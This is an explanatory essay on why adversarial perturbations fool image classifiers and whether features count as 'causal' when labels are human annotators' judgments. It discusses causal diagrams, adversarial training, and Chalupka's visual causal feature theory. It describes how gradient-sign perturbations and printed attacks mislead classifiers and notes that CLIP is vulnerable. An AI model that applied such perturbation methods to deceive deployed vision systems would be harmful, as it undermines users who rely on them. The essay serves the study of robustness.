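# What counts as a causal feature when image labels are human perceptual judgments

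## How images get labels, and why it matters for adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "dog", "frog" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values that are set by training on labelled images. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong, but so slightly that people notice nothing wrong with it. Researchers have studied these images for more than a decade and still disagree about why they exist. According to several of their explanations, which use causal language, the classifier has come to rely on patterns that go together with the label but do not cause it. This is a claim about labels as much as about images, and in many datasets the labels came from people who looked at the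 images and reported what they saw.

### What a classifier learns from

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. A network is trained on many of these lists, each paired with a label. The network predicts a label, and the training procedure computes a "loss" that is large when the prediction is bad, then adjusts the network's values slightly to reduce it. The goal is the lowest average loss over all the pairs. This goal is defined without reference to what a dog is, how the photographer took the picture, or how anyone chose the label.

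An annotation label records the judgment of an annotator, a person who looks at an image and labels it. Some labels come from elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a paper on learning patterns that hold across different environments, gives the example of an X-ray paired with the result of a tumour biopsy on the same patient. The biopsy result does not depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray. A classifier trains the same way on both kinds of label.

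### A change that people do not notice

The best-known adversarial example starts from a photograph of a panda that a network recognised correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out whether raising or lowering each colour value in the picture would increase the network's loss. They then moved every value in the direction that increased the loss, all by the same tiny amount, which corresponded to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The network's answer changed from "panda", with 57.7% confidence, to "gibbon", with 99.3%. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints these figures and notes that the change is not visible to a human. A small change chosen to alter a classifier's answer is called an adversarial perturbation.

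Such small steps can matter because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of n input values by a weight and adding the results. If the weights have average size m, and someone shifts every input by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average weight is 0.01 and the shift is 0.03, each value adds about 0.0003 to the score, and together they add more than 0.9. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same thing to happen.

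Experiments usually define a small change by limiting how much each colour value can change. A common limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and the attacker can change every value at once. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used larger photographs and allowed changes of up to 16, which they judged would look like slight noise if viewers noticed them at all. They also printed altered pictures on an office printer and photographed the prints with a phone. Many of the photographed prints still fooled the classifier, including one of a washing machine.

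The limit on permitted changes is a stand-in for human judgment. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that they choose the set of permitted changes to capture "perceptual similarity between images", and left better measures of it to future research. The same paper made adversarial training the standard defence. Each training step searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the network to do better on the changed image. That image has an inherited label, meaning that it keeps the original's label without anyone looking at it to label it. Goodfellow and colleagues had already remarked that in this kind of training, a rule that copies labels from nearby points replaces the human labeller.

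Adversarial training makes models much more robust but lowers their accuracy on untouched images. In 2017 the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of untouched test images correctly and 45.8% under the 20-step version of their attack. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust of 98 published models now reaches 93.6% on untouched images and 75.28% under attack at the 8/255 limit, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on untouched images. So the best defended model still gets about one picture in four wrong under changes that are meant to be invisible. Undefended models do far worse. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026), the accuracy of ordinary networks trained on five sets of medical images fell to at most 0.04% at a limit of only 4/255. The weakness also extends beyond small classifiers.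 *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports severe vulnerability at 8/255 in the original CLIP, an image encoder used in many systems that combine pictures and text.

### Features, predictive and non-robust

Much of the debate about causes depends on what "feature" means. A feature is any function that takes an image's pixel values and returns a number. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues give the example of "how furry the image is" in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. "The average of every second pixel in the top row" would also be a feature. A feature does not need to have a name or be something anyone could see.

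A feature is predictive if it is statistically associated with the label in a given dataset. Ilyas and colleagues express this as a formula for two classes. Suppose the label y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the feature f is scaled so that its average over the dataset is zero. The feature is predictive if the average of y × f(x) over all image-label pairs is above zero, which means f tends to be higher for dogs than for cats. It is also robust if that average stays above zero when an adversary can make the permitted change to each image that lowers y × f(x) the most. A non-robust feature is predictive but fails this worst-case test. For instance, if the average is 0.3 and a permitted change can push the feature by 0.5 in either direction, the worst-case average is −0.2, so the feature is now associated with the wrong class.

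Ordinary training does not favor robust features, such as a tail or a pair of ears, over faint, non-robust patterns that predict the label equally well. A network that ignored the faint patterns would be less accurate. For example, Mouton and colleagues' medical networks reached 88.55% accuracy on one set of tissue images with ordinary training, but 76.08% with adversarial training, which discourages non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial perturbations work largely by flipping non-robust features, and supported this with an experiment in which networks learned from deliberately relabelled images.

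They did not say that using non-robust features is the only way to fool a network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use these features from "adversarial bugs", which do not directly use them. The causal question arises mainly for the first group, since a bug need not correspond to any pattern that predicts the label.

### What it means to cause something

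When a barometer's needle drops, rain is likely, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) uses this old example to separate predicting from causing, and adds that the reading may well cause someone to pack an umbrella. Pushing the needle down before that person walks past would make them pack the umbrella even under a blue sky.

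Pushing the needle down with a finger is an intervention, a change that someone makes to one thing from outside while leaving its surroundings as they were. Here, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second or its probability. Statisticians use different notation for observing something and intervening on it. P(rain | needle low) is the chance of rain on days when the needle happens to be low, which is high. P(rain | do(needle low)) is the chance of rain on days when somebody has forced the needle down, which is the same as the usual chance of rain.

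A causal diagram records such facts as arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B. For the barometer it looks like this:

weather ← air pressure → needle → umbrella

A barometer's needle predicts the weather because air pressure affects both, though neither causes the other. In an image dataset, a confounder is an outside variable that affects both the image and its label in this way.

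The same needle is thus a cause of one thing and only a sign of another, so asking whether a feature is causal makes little sense without saying what it is supposed to cause. A feature is a causal feature of a label if changing it by editing the image changes the label or its probability. The editing test is a thought experiment in which we ask whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image before it was labelled.

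### The puzzle

Some researchers hold that classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because they use non-causal features. In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) divide the factors that produce an image into "content", which determines the label, and "style", which does not. Style can still help predict the label once the image is given, and an attacker can exploit a network that relies on this association. They blame style because adversarial perturbations do not affect human decisions. They reason that a change to anything relevant to the task would have altered people's answers as well as the network's, so the perturbation must have changed something irrelevant to the task.

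Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021) take a similar position in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*. They postulate that non-robust features are spurious correlations that come from "related but non-causal features". Their example is the digit "1". Handwritten images of it contain many vertical edges, so a network can do well by counting vertical edges without learning the digit's shape. An attacker can then mislead the network by adding a few faint edges.

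Three papers from 2026 use this idea. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, a survey, says that a model relying on non-causal features is vulnerable to adversarial manipulation and to changes in the data. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* claims that causal features remain predictive under interventions, while non-causal shortcuts do not. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues call the background behind an object "non-causal", though they also found that accuracy drops for many classes when the background is removed.

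However, *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) describes an experiment that artificially tied the colour of CIFAR-10 images to their class. The stronger this spurious link, the better the trained networks withstood attack, as long as the link also held in the test images. A likely reason is that a small perturbation cannot undo a broad shift in colour. If so, a feature can be both spurious and robust, and spuriousness alone does not explain why networks are easy to fool.

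Now consider where the labels came from. An annotator who sorts photographs into "cat" and "dog" never meets the animal. In the plain case, what reaches the annotator is the picture on a screen, and the picture is pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* closes with a dialogue between two invented graduate students, and one of them, Eric, draws the consequence. In most image classification, he says, "we predict human annotations" from pixels and hope that the machine imitates the process by which people produced them. For Eric this makes the task causal: the pixels come first, and the label is their effect. (His friend Irma supplies the biopsy as an exception.)

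Put this together with the claim about non-causal features and something looks wrong. For an annotation label the diagram seems to be very short:

pixels → annotator's judgment → label

A faint texture may be correlated with the label "cat" across thousands of photographs. The texture is a pattern in the pixels, and an annotator produced each label by judging those pixels. The texture therefore seems to lie on the causal path to the label, as does every other pixel pattern that predicts it, whether robust or not. The label is like an umbrella that someone carries after reading a barometer, since the reading affects that decision even though it doesn't affect the weather. It is then hard to see which features the word "non-causal" could describe.

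One proposed solution is that annotators may receive all the pixels but respond to only some of the patterns in them. Similarly, the person who packed the umbrella saw the barometer's brass case as well as its needle, but presumably acted on the needle alone. Tang and colleagues come close to this view when they ask why human vision ignores predictive features that much simpler systems pick up. They suppose that some mechanism in human vision ignores these features deliberately. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) observes that people recognise objects accurately yet seem hard to fool with perturbations built for networks, and takes this to suggest that "humans do not use non-robust features". Ilyas and colleagues, who do not base their argument on causation, call adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric" phenomenon, because only a human standard separates the robust features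 from the rest.

When the labels are annotation labels, "non-causal" may mean "not used by human perception". If so, the word describes the annotators rather than the animals in the photographs, and a feature could be non-causal for one group of annotators and causal for another who looked longer or at a larger screen. It would also matter whether "not used" is the same as "not noticed", because a viewer might fail to notice a change and still give a different answer slightly more often than before.

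## Does the image cause the label, or the label the image?

Researchers have proposed several causal diagrams for image classification. One runs from pixels through an annotator's judgment to a label. Another runs from the label to the image, and in a third, something hidden causes both. Researchers mostly argue about handwritten digits, so the examples here are three ways of making a dataset of scanned digits labeled 0 to 9.

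- An organiser reads digits aloud from a list, volunteers write them down, and the list supplies the labels (label → image).
- Volunteers write whatever digits they like and type each intended digit into a form, without looking back at the paper (image ← intention → label).
- Strangers who never met the volunteers look at the scans and report which digits they see (image → label).

All three procedures could produce the same images with the same labels, and a network would learn the same thing from each. They differ in how editing an image would affect its label. Suppose someone digitally erases the top bar of a 7 before anyone labels the scan, so that it looks like a 1. The strangers would answer "1", but the organiser's list and the volunteer's form would still have a 7. By the editing test, the image causes the label only when strangers read it.

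Changing the label instead of the image shows how the list differs from the form. If the organiser changes a 7 on the list to a 1 before reading it out, the volunteer writes a 1 instead of a 7, but a typing error in the form doesn't change what is written on the paper.

### When the label comes first

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) describe digit recognition as anticausal prediction, which means predicting a cause from its effect. A person intends to write a 7, the intention causes a hand movement, and the movement produces an image. They conclude that "in that sense the class label Y causes the image X". Here Y is the writer's intention, not anyone's reading of the finished digit.

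They also assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect contains no information about how often each cause occurs. The way people draw a 7 should not depend on how many 7s they have to write. P(X | Y), the chance of each image given the intended digit, then stays the same when some digits become more common. A classifier needs the reverse, P(Y | X), and Bayes' rule computes that from both the handwriting and the frequencies:

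P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y) / P(X)

Suppose that 4% of intended 7s and 2% of intended 1s come out as the same ambiguous scrawl. Two out of three such scrawls are 7s if people write 1s and 7s equally often, but only one in three is a 7 if they write 1s four times as often. The best guess changes even though everybody's handwriting stays the same. Anticausal prediction is therefore unstable when label frequencies change, and a classifier can correct for this by learning P(X | Y) and updating the frequencies.

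The assumption also bears on unlabelled images. Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, which show only how common each kind of image is, P(X). If intended digits cause the images, typical 1s and typical 7s should form two clusters with few scrawls in between, and a classifier can put its boundary in the gap after seeing only a few labels. If the image causes the label, P(X) should contain no information about P(Y | X), and more unlabelled images should not help. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) writes the two cases as assignments, in which the right-hand side produces the left:

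causal: Y := f(X, noise)
anticausal: X := f(Y, noise)

Schölkopf and colleagues checked this prediction against other groups' published results. Of 31 regression problems, where the target is a number, they judged seven to be anticausal and nine causal. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven anticausal problems (p = 0.0156) but made no significant difference in the causal ones (p = 0.65). Among 26 classification problems, unlabelled data helped in several that they called anticausal or confounded and did not significantly help in the three causal ones. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) still cites this analysis as support.

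This evidence is modest because there were few causal datasets and the researchers sorted the problems by their own judgment. For classification, they also grouped anticausal and confounded datasets together, because unlabelled data could help in both. Even a clear result would therefore not distinguish the organiser's list from the volunteer's form.

### When an annotator reads the image

In the dialogue that closes *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Irma recalls a lecture in which Schölkopf called MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, anticausal. Eric heard the same lecture but disagrees, because he thinks the pixels cause the label. He adds that several people often annotate each image to make the label nearly deterministic. If annotation is nearly deterministic and works the same way everywhere, P(label | pixels) stays the same even when the mix of images changes. Irma concludes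 that ordinary training then has a good chance of success.

A drawing that accompanies the dialogue puts both views into one chain. For digits it would be:

writer's intention → pixels → annotator's label

The intention causes the pixels, and the pixels cause the annotator's answer, so predicting the intention from the pixels is anticausal, while predicting the annotator's answer from them is causal. Eric and Schölkopf can agree on this whole chain because they use the word "label" for opposite ends of it.

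Much depends on Eric's two conditions, though. In *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020) show a handwritten digit that could be a 3 or a 5, and remark that different labellers bring different mindsets. Which digit a reader sees depends on which one they expect. Two groups of annotators could therefore label the same pixels differently, even though the pixels cause the label in both groups. An arrow from image to label guarantees a stable P(label | pixels) only if the annotators' habits are stable too.

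The claim about unlabelled images is also less secure for annotators. Lopez-Paz (2016), in *From Dependence to Causation*, points out that the independence assumption fails when an effect depends on how common its cause is. His examples include precious stones, whose price depends on their rarity. Annotators' answers may be similar, because people learn to read from the handwriting around them and presumably put the border between 1 and 7 where few written digits fall. Unlabelled scans would then help to predict the answers, even though the image causes the answer. So good results from semi-supervised learning on digits would be only weak evidence against Eric's diagram.

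Networks can rely on patterns that later fail, even if P(label | pixels) is stable. Irma and Eric discuss three other reasons why this can happen.

One is a lack of overlap between the images used in training and those the network is later used on. The support of a dataset is the set of images that can occur in it, and the data give no information about the labels of images outside the support. For example, a network trained on digits written in ballpoint pen has no data on digits made of neon tubing. Irma says that without prior knowledge we have no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the supports it was trained on.

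Another reason networks learn misleading patterns is that they have too little data for their size. Neural networks often have at least as many adjustable values as training examples, so many different settings fit the training data perfectly. According to Irma, training tends to produce the simplest of these, and a misleading pattern is often simpler than the real one. For example, a large green area is easier to detect than the shape of a cow. In her numerical example, the label is a million times a combination of its causes, and its effects are the label multiplied by another million. Predicting the label from its causes takes enormous weights, while predicting it from its effects takes only tiny ones. The trained network therefore relies mostly on the effects, even though their relation to the label changes tenfold between the two training environments.

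The third reason is that the model has too little capacity. Suppose the label is the square of the input, Y = X², and the model can only multiply X by a constant. The only rule of this form that stays the same across environments predicts zero for every input, even though X is the sole cause of Y.

A network can depend on an unreliable pattern even when every arrow into the label starts at the pixels. The dialogue does not discuss adversarial perturbations, but its point about support may apply to them. An altered photograph can be within one brightness step of the original at every pixel and still be an image a camera would practically never record. In *CausalAdv*, Zhang and colleagues assume that natural and perturbed images have the same support because perturbations are usually bounded, but a bound on size does not by itself ensure this.

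Knowing the causal mechanism would help with images outside the support of the observed data. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) describes causal relations as robust knowledge that holds beyond that support. For annotation labels, this would be knowledge of how people respond to images, including images that no dataset contains.

### A hidden cause of both

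Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, reject both the causal and the anticausal view. Under their "Agnostic Hypothesis", hidden factors that they call Nature Variables cause the image and the label separately:

image ← hidden factors → label

They regard the other two views as special cases. The problem becomes anticausal when labelling errors are small enough for the label to stand in for the hidden factors, and causal when the image reveals those factors almost perfectly and can stand in for them. In general, they expect the link from hidden factors to label to be stable, but the link from image to label can change because the same image can come from different hidden factors, and the best guess among them depends on how common each one is. Unlabelled images can help for the same reason as in the anticausal case, but editing the image does not change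 the label.

One of their arguments for this diagram is that the causal view conflicts with experience, since learned mappings from images to labels vary between settings and are easy to attack. But attackers fool the network's mapping, and its weakness does not show that annotators' answers are unstable. The dialogue between Eric and Irma offers other explanations for a network's failures.

Another argument assumes that changing a cause changes its effect. Lu and colleagues say that changing a digit's image would change its label, and that changing the label would change the image. Since the two cannot cause each other, they infer that something hidden must cause both. But they seem to use "label" in two senses. Changing the digit that someone intends to write changes the image, but changing the entry in the dataset does not. Their own diagram also has no arrow from image to label. If the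 diagram is right, editing the image would not change the label, which contradicts their premise that it would.

They also appeal to Reichenbach's principle of the common cause, which says that if two things are statistically dependent, either one causes the other or something else causes both. They see no convincing evidence that the image causes the label or that the label causes the image, so they choose the common cause. For a particular dataset, though, one can find out who wrote the labels and what they were looking at, instead of working by elimination.

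Liu and colleagues make a better case for a common cause, using the example of a photographer who takes a picture of a scene and then labels it. Distracting the photographer may corrupt the label but does not change the picture. Breaking part of the camera's sensor changes the picture but not the label, since the photographer has seen the scene. If the object had been a different shape, both the picture and the label would have been different. So in this example, neither the image nor the label causes the other.

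This works because the photographer was there. An annotator who has only the file depends on the sensor, so their answer will change if enough of it breaks. The example shows that an object can affect its label without going through the pixels when the labeller has another source of information about it.

Liu and colleagues then divide the hidden factors into semantic factors, such as an object's shape, which affect both the image and the label, and variation factors, such as the background, which affect only the image. The two are often correlated, since desks are often in workspaces and beds in bedrooms, but putting a desk in a bedroom does not change its label to "bed".

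### Moving one arrow in the content-and-style diagram

The content and style of Zhang and colleagues play nearly the same roles, except that they assume content and style to be independent. The core of their diagram is:

style → image ← content → label

The full version of the diagram also shows the attack. Arrows run from the image, the label and the network's adjustable values to the perturbation, and from the image and the perturbation to the perturbed image. No arrow runs from the image to the label. Zhang and colleagues drew the diagram from background knowledge instead of inferring it from data, and the arrow from content to label reflects their assumption that only content is relevant to the task.

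*Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) sets out the rules needed to work out what this implies. Statistical association can travel along a path of arrows, whichever way they point. In a chain, A → B → C, it passes through B unless we know the value of B. The same is true of a fork, A ← B → C. In a collider, A → B ← C, A and C are unrelated at first, but learning B, or something that B causes, links them. For instance, a photograph may be dark because the room was dim or because the exposure was short. Room light and exposure may be unrelated in general, but if we know that the picture is dark and the room was bright, we can infer that the exposure was short.

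In the diagram of Zhang and colleagues, the image is a collider between style and content. Style is independent of the label until the image is known. Style then becomes informative about content, which determines the label, so style and label become associated. Zhang and colleagues hold that networks are vulnerable because they rely on this association. The arrows for the attack don't affect it, since any path from style to label through the perturbation passes through another collider and stays closed as long as we know neither the perturbation nor the perturbed image.

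Now move one arrow, so that the label depends on the image and on nothing else, as it does when an annotator sees only the picture:

style → image → label, with content → image

Style is now an indirect cause of the label, because changing the style can change the image and thereby the label. No other path connects them, so style and label are independent given the image. Moving the arrow has therefore removed the association that Zhang and colleagues blame, and has made style, which they call a nuisance, a cause of the label.

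A small example shows both effects. Content and style are each 0 or 1, decided by separate coin tosses, and the "image" is their sum. In one dataset, the label is a copy of the content. In the other, an annotator who sees only the sum answers 0 when it is 0, answers 1 when it is 2, and tosses a coin when it is 1.

| Chance that the label is 1 | Label copies the content | Annotator reads the image |
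|---|---|---|
| After setting style to 0, or to 1 | 50%, or 50% | 25%, or 75% |
| When the image is 1 and style is 0, or 1 | 100%, or 0% | 50%, or 50% |
| When the image is 0, 1, or 2 | 0%, 50%, or 100% | 0%, 50%, or 100% |

In the first row, style affects the label only when an annotator reads the image. In the second, style is informative about the label given the image only when the label copies the content. In the last row, the two datasets are the same. A network can learn only from this last row, because it receives images and labels but not the style, so training it the same way on either dataset would leave it equally easy to fool. This holds beyond the example, because for any labels that come straight from content, we can imagine an annotator who would give each image the same labels with the same probabilities. Whether style counts as non-causal therefore cannot by itself explain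 why a network is vulnerable.

The idea of an association "given the image" also has a problem. If style were a feature, meaning a function of the pixels, the image would fix its value, and style could not vary with anything else once the image is given. The association exists only if style is a hidden factor that the image does not fully reveal, and a network has access to such a factor only through the image.

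The success of the training method in *CausalAdv* does not show which diagram is right either. Zhang and colleagues report that the method makes networks more robust, but they were surprised to find that it closely resembles existing forms of adversarial training, which researchers had developed without the paper's diagram.

The result of moving the arrow holds only under two conditions. First, we must know the original image, because the inherited label belongs to it. If we know only the perturbed image, some uncertainty about the original may remain, and style may still help predict the label. Second, the image must be the label's only source. If a photographer labels pictures partly from memory, both the image and the content have arrows to the label, and style and label are again associated given the image.

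### The annotator as a measuring instrument

Chaibub Neto considers the objection that looking at a picture causes people to label it a cow or a camel. He grants that this can be argued, but distinguishes this "human cognition causal process" from the real-world process that produces the data. He models only the real-world process. In his diagram the animal causes the pixels, because pixels in a picture cannot cause a real cow.

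This choice makes sense because people who build a classifier usually want it to identify the object, and they have little interest in annotators' opinions for their own sake. A post office, for example, wants to deliver a letter to the house number the sender meant to write. On this view an annotator is a measuring instrument, like a thermometer. When a nurse writes down a thermometer reading of 38.5 degrees, the doctor treats it as the patient's temperature. As long as the instrument is accurate, a causal diagram can leave it out and have an arrow straight from the fever to the chart. Lu and colleagues allow the same simplification when they let labels with few errors stand in for the hidden factors.

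The arrow that bypasses the pixels then gives "non-causal" a clear and useful meaning. A green pasture does not make an animal a cow, even if the two often appear together, and a classifier that depends on the pasture will fail on a cow at the beach. On this view, annotators can also be wrong, for example when all of them read a badly written 7 as a 1. If the goal were only to predict their answers, a unanimous answer could not be a mistake. The case for this view is even stronger when the label comes from a separate test, such as a biopsy.

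An instrument that is accurate in normal use may give a false reading when someone interferes with it. Holding a thermometer against a hot lamp raises its reading but not the patient's temperature. Editing an image is the same kind of interference. If the label names the object that was in front of the camera, no edit can change it. Someone could replace every pixel of a cat photograph with those of a dog, and the correct label would still be "cat". By the test that a feature is causal only if editing it changes the label, no feature of the image would then be causal, whether ears and whiskers or faint texture.

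The arrow that bypasses the pixels therefore separates content from style among the hidden factors, but not robust from non-robust features among the pixel patterns. To connect these two distinctions, Zhang and colleagues argue that people do not change their decisions when they see the edited pixels. This argument relies on an arrow from the image to a person's judgment, which their diagram does not contain.

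## A definition of the features that cause an annotator's answer

In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka and colleagues ask what it is about an image that causes a perceiving system to behave in a certain way. The system can be a person, an animal, a robot or a single neuron. The cause may be obvious, as when a driver moves off because the light turned green, or it may take research to find. For example, they cite evidence that people find faces more attractive when the features are more symmetrical. An annotator's answer is also a behaviour in response to an image, so the definition applies to annotation labels without changes.

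### Pixels constitute features

If pixels cause an annotator's answer, it is tempting to put the features in between:

pixels → features → answer

Chalupka and colleagues reject the first arrow because they hold that pixels constitute features, as atoms constitute a table, rather than cause them. With a cause and its effect, such as air pressure and a barometer's needle, someone could change one independently of the other, at least to some extent. But nobody can add a horizontal bar to an image without changing any pixels, because the bar is some of those pixels being black.

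The pixels that cause an annotator's answer can also form a texture that makes no difference to the answer. Similarly, a table's atoms hold up a plate and give the table its colour, but repainting the table does not make the plate fall. This weakens the argument that every pattern in the pixels must cause the label.

Chalupka and colleagues use three kinds of variable to find out which features make a difference to a behaviour. I is the image. T is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it does not. H stands for the hidden facts about the world that produced the image, some of which may be confounders that also affect T directly. They assume that the behaviour comes after the image and that the image contains no record of it, so T cannot cause anything in I.

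### Seeing an image and making one

Their running example uses black-and-white images and two hidden coin tosses, H1 and H2. If H1 is 1, the image contains a vertical bar, meaning a complete column of black pixels. If H2 is 1, it contains a horizontal bar, a complete row. The rest is random. The chance of T depends on whether the image contains a horizontal bar and on H1 itself:

H2 → image → T, with H1 → image and H1 → T

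Chalupka (2017) suggests a way to picture this in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, a doctoral thesis that develops the theory further. T could be whether a certain neuron fires well above its usual rate within half a second, and H1 could be whether there is a tree nearby. The table gives the probability of T for each type of image, calculated from the thesis's numbers.

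| The image contains | Chance of T when the image occurs by itself | Chance of T when someone edits an image into this form |
|---|---|---|
| Both bars | 100% | 83% |
| Only a horizontal bar | 67% | 83% |
| Only a vertical bar | 33% | 17% |
| Neither bar | 0% | 17% |

The middle column is P(T | I), the chance of T given that a certain image has occurred. The right-hand column is P(T | man(I)), where "man", short for "manipulation", marks an intervention on the pixels. Both are averages over the hidden facts:

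P(T | I = i) = Σ P(T | I = i, H) × P(H | I = i)

P(T | man(I = i)) = Σ P(T | I = i, H) × P(H)

They differ only in the last factor. An image that occurs by itself is evidence about the world that produced it, but an image made by editing is not. For example, if an image with only a horizontal bar occurred by itself, H1 must be 0, because otherwise there would be a vertical bar too. The chance of T is then 67%. If someone made the same image by editing, H1 is still an even coin toss. The chance of T is 67% if H1 is 0 and 100% if H1 is 1, which averages to 83%.

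### The visual cause and the spurious correlate

Chalupka and colleagues partition all possible images in two ways. The observational partition groups images with the same P(T | I), and the causal partition groups images with the same P(T | man(I)). In the bars example, the observational partition has four groups and the causal partition has two: images with a horizontal bar and images without one.

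The visual cause, C, is the variable that identifies an image's causal group. In the example, C is the presence of a horizontal bar. The spurious correlate, S, distinguishes the observational groups within a causal group. Here, S is the presence of a vertical bar. T occurs for two thirds of the images with a vertical bar and one third of those without one, so the vertical bar helps predict T. But adding a vertical bar to an image has no effect on T, because it does not change H1.

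Together, C and S contain all the information in the image that helps predict T, so P(T | I) = P(T | C, S). Chalupka and colleagues also prove that no variable more compact than C and S together contains all of this information.

A researcher can estimate P(T | I) from enough observations, but estimating P(T | man(I)) requires experiments, and there are far too many images to test them all. Even at 10 by 10 pixels, there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images. The paper's main result, the Causal Coarsening Theorem, reduces the number of experiments needed. Apart from coincidences, images with the same P(T | I) also have the same effect on T. The causal partition is therefore a coarsening of the observational one, meaning it can merge whole groups but never splits one. A researcher can learn the observational groups from existing data, test one image from each, and merge the groups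 that have the same effect. In the bars example, this takes four experiments.

An example shows what kind of coincidence the theorem excludes. Suppose the chance of T were exactly 50% for images with only a horizontal bar and also for images with only a vertical bar. These images would form a single observational group, although only the horizontal bar affects T, and testing one image would give the wrong result for half the group. The theorem states that such exact ties have measure zero, so someone who picked the probabilities at random would have no chance of hitting one. (Chalupka and colleagues describe the two bars as equally correlated with T, which would be just such a tie. In the numbers above, the horizontal bar is the better predictor.)

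Jiji Zhang pointed out an error in the first version of the theorem. The corrected version holds fixed both the causal partition and a "confounding partition", which groups images that each hidden state is equally likely to produce. Chalupka cautions that a coarse visual cause exists only if many different images have exactly the same effect, and this too has measure zero if the probabilities are random. So the theorem is useful only if the world contains such regularities, at least approximately.

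### Teaching a network to edit the cause

A network that has learned C can help to change C in an image. Chalupka and colleagues define a "manipulator" as a function that takes an image and returns the most similar image with a different value of C. The edit can be tiny. In the bars example, a perfect manipulator would remove a horizontal bar by turning one black pixel white, because the bar has to be a complete row.

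Their grating experiment tested this on simulated images with at most one bar of each kind and about 3% random black pixels. They trained a network with one layer of 100 units on causal labels derived with the help of the theorem. The network then edited images to switch the cause on or off. They looked up the true effect of each edited image, added the image to the training data with its correct label, and retrained the network. In the first round, almost 40% of the edits failed to change the cause even though the network classified it as changed. After twenty rounds, about 6% failed. By then the network edited horizontal bars, left vertical ones unchanged, and altered fewer irrelevant pixels.

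The failed edits resemble adversarial examples, since they changed the network's prediction without changing the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Chalupka and colleagues say their procedure could be seen as an attempt to train a classifier that resists such examples. Unlike standard adversarial training, it gives every altered image a new label instead of keeping the original image's label.

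The new labels in the grating experiment came from a simulation whose cause was known in advance, but in a second experiment people supplied them. The images were handwritten digits from MNIST, and the behaviour was whether a person sees a given digit, such as a 7. Chalupka and colleagues trained ten networks, one for each digit, on 5,000 images each, half showing that digit and half showing others. They then used each network to alter 1,000 of its training images so that its digit would appear or disappear.

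They showed the resulting 10,000 images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a random mix of 250 images from all ten networks and typed a digit for each one, or a question mark if there was no recognisable digit. Five workers judged each image, and the majority decided its label. Each round took 200 workers. The networks then trained on the newly labelled images and produced the next batch.

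The error fell from round to round, as in the grating experiment. The edits also became larger, whereas in the grating experiment their size had hardly changed. Chalupka and colleagues explain that a successful manipulator has to alter significant parts of a digit, such as whole strokes. Presumably the early networks were sensitive to small changes that did not affect what the workers saw.

However, the experiment could not have detected weak effects on people. Chalupka and colleagues assumed for simplicity that each image looks like a 7 either to everyone or to no one, and a majority vote hides most disagreement. Suppose an edit lowers the share of people who see a 7 from 99% to 90%. A single worker would answer "7" nine percentage points less often, but a majority of five workers would still answer "7" 99.1% of the time. A feature can therefore clearly affect individual answers while barely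 affecting the label.

### When nothing confounds the image and the answer

Chalupka and colleagues remark that MNIST, like any standard vision dataset, is "already causal data". Their reason is that people assign the labels in an experimental setting. An annotator who sees only the picture cannot be influenced by the hidden facts in any other way, so once the image is given, H makes no further difference to the answer:

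P(T | I = i, H) = P(T | I = i)

Put this into the formula for a manipulated image. The term P(T | I = i) no longer depends on H and can move outside the sum, and the probabilities P(H) add up to 1:

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | I = i) × Σ P(H) = P(T | I = i)

If nothing confounds the image and the answer, each answer has the same probability whether we observe an image or make it by editing. The observational and causal partitions are then the same, so S takes only one value, and an annotation label has no spurious correlate in this sense. Whether the condition holds depends on how people built the dataset, since annotators may have information besides the image, such as the search word used to find it.

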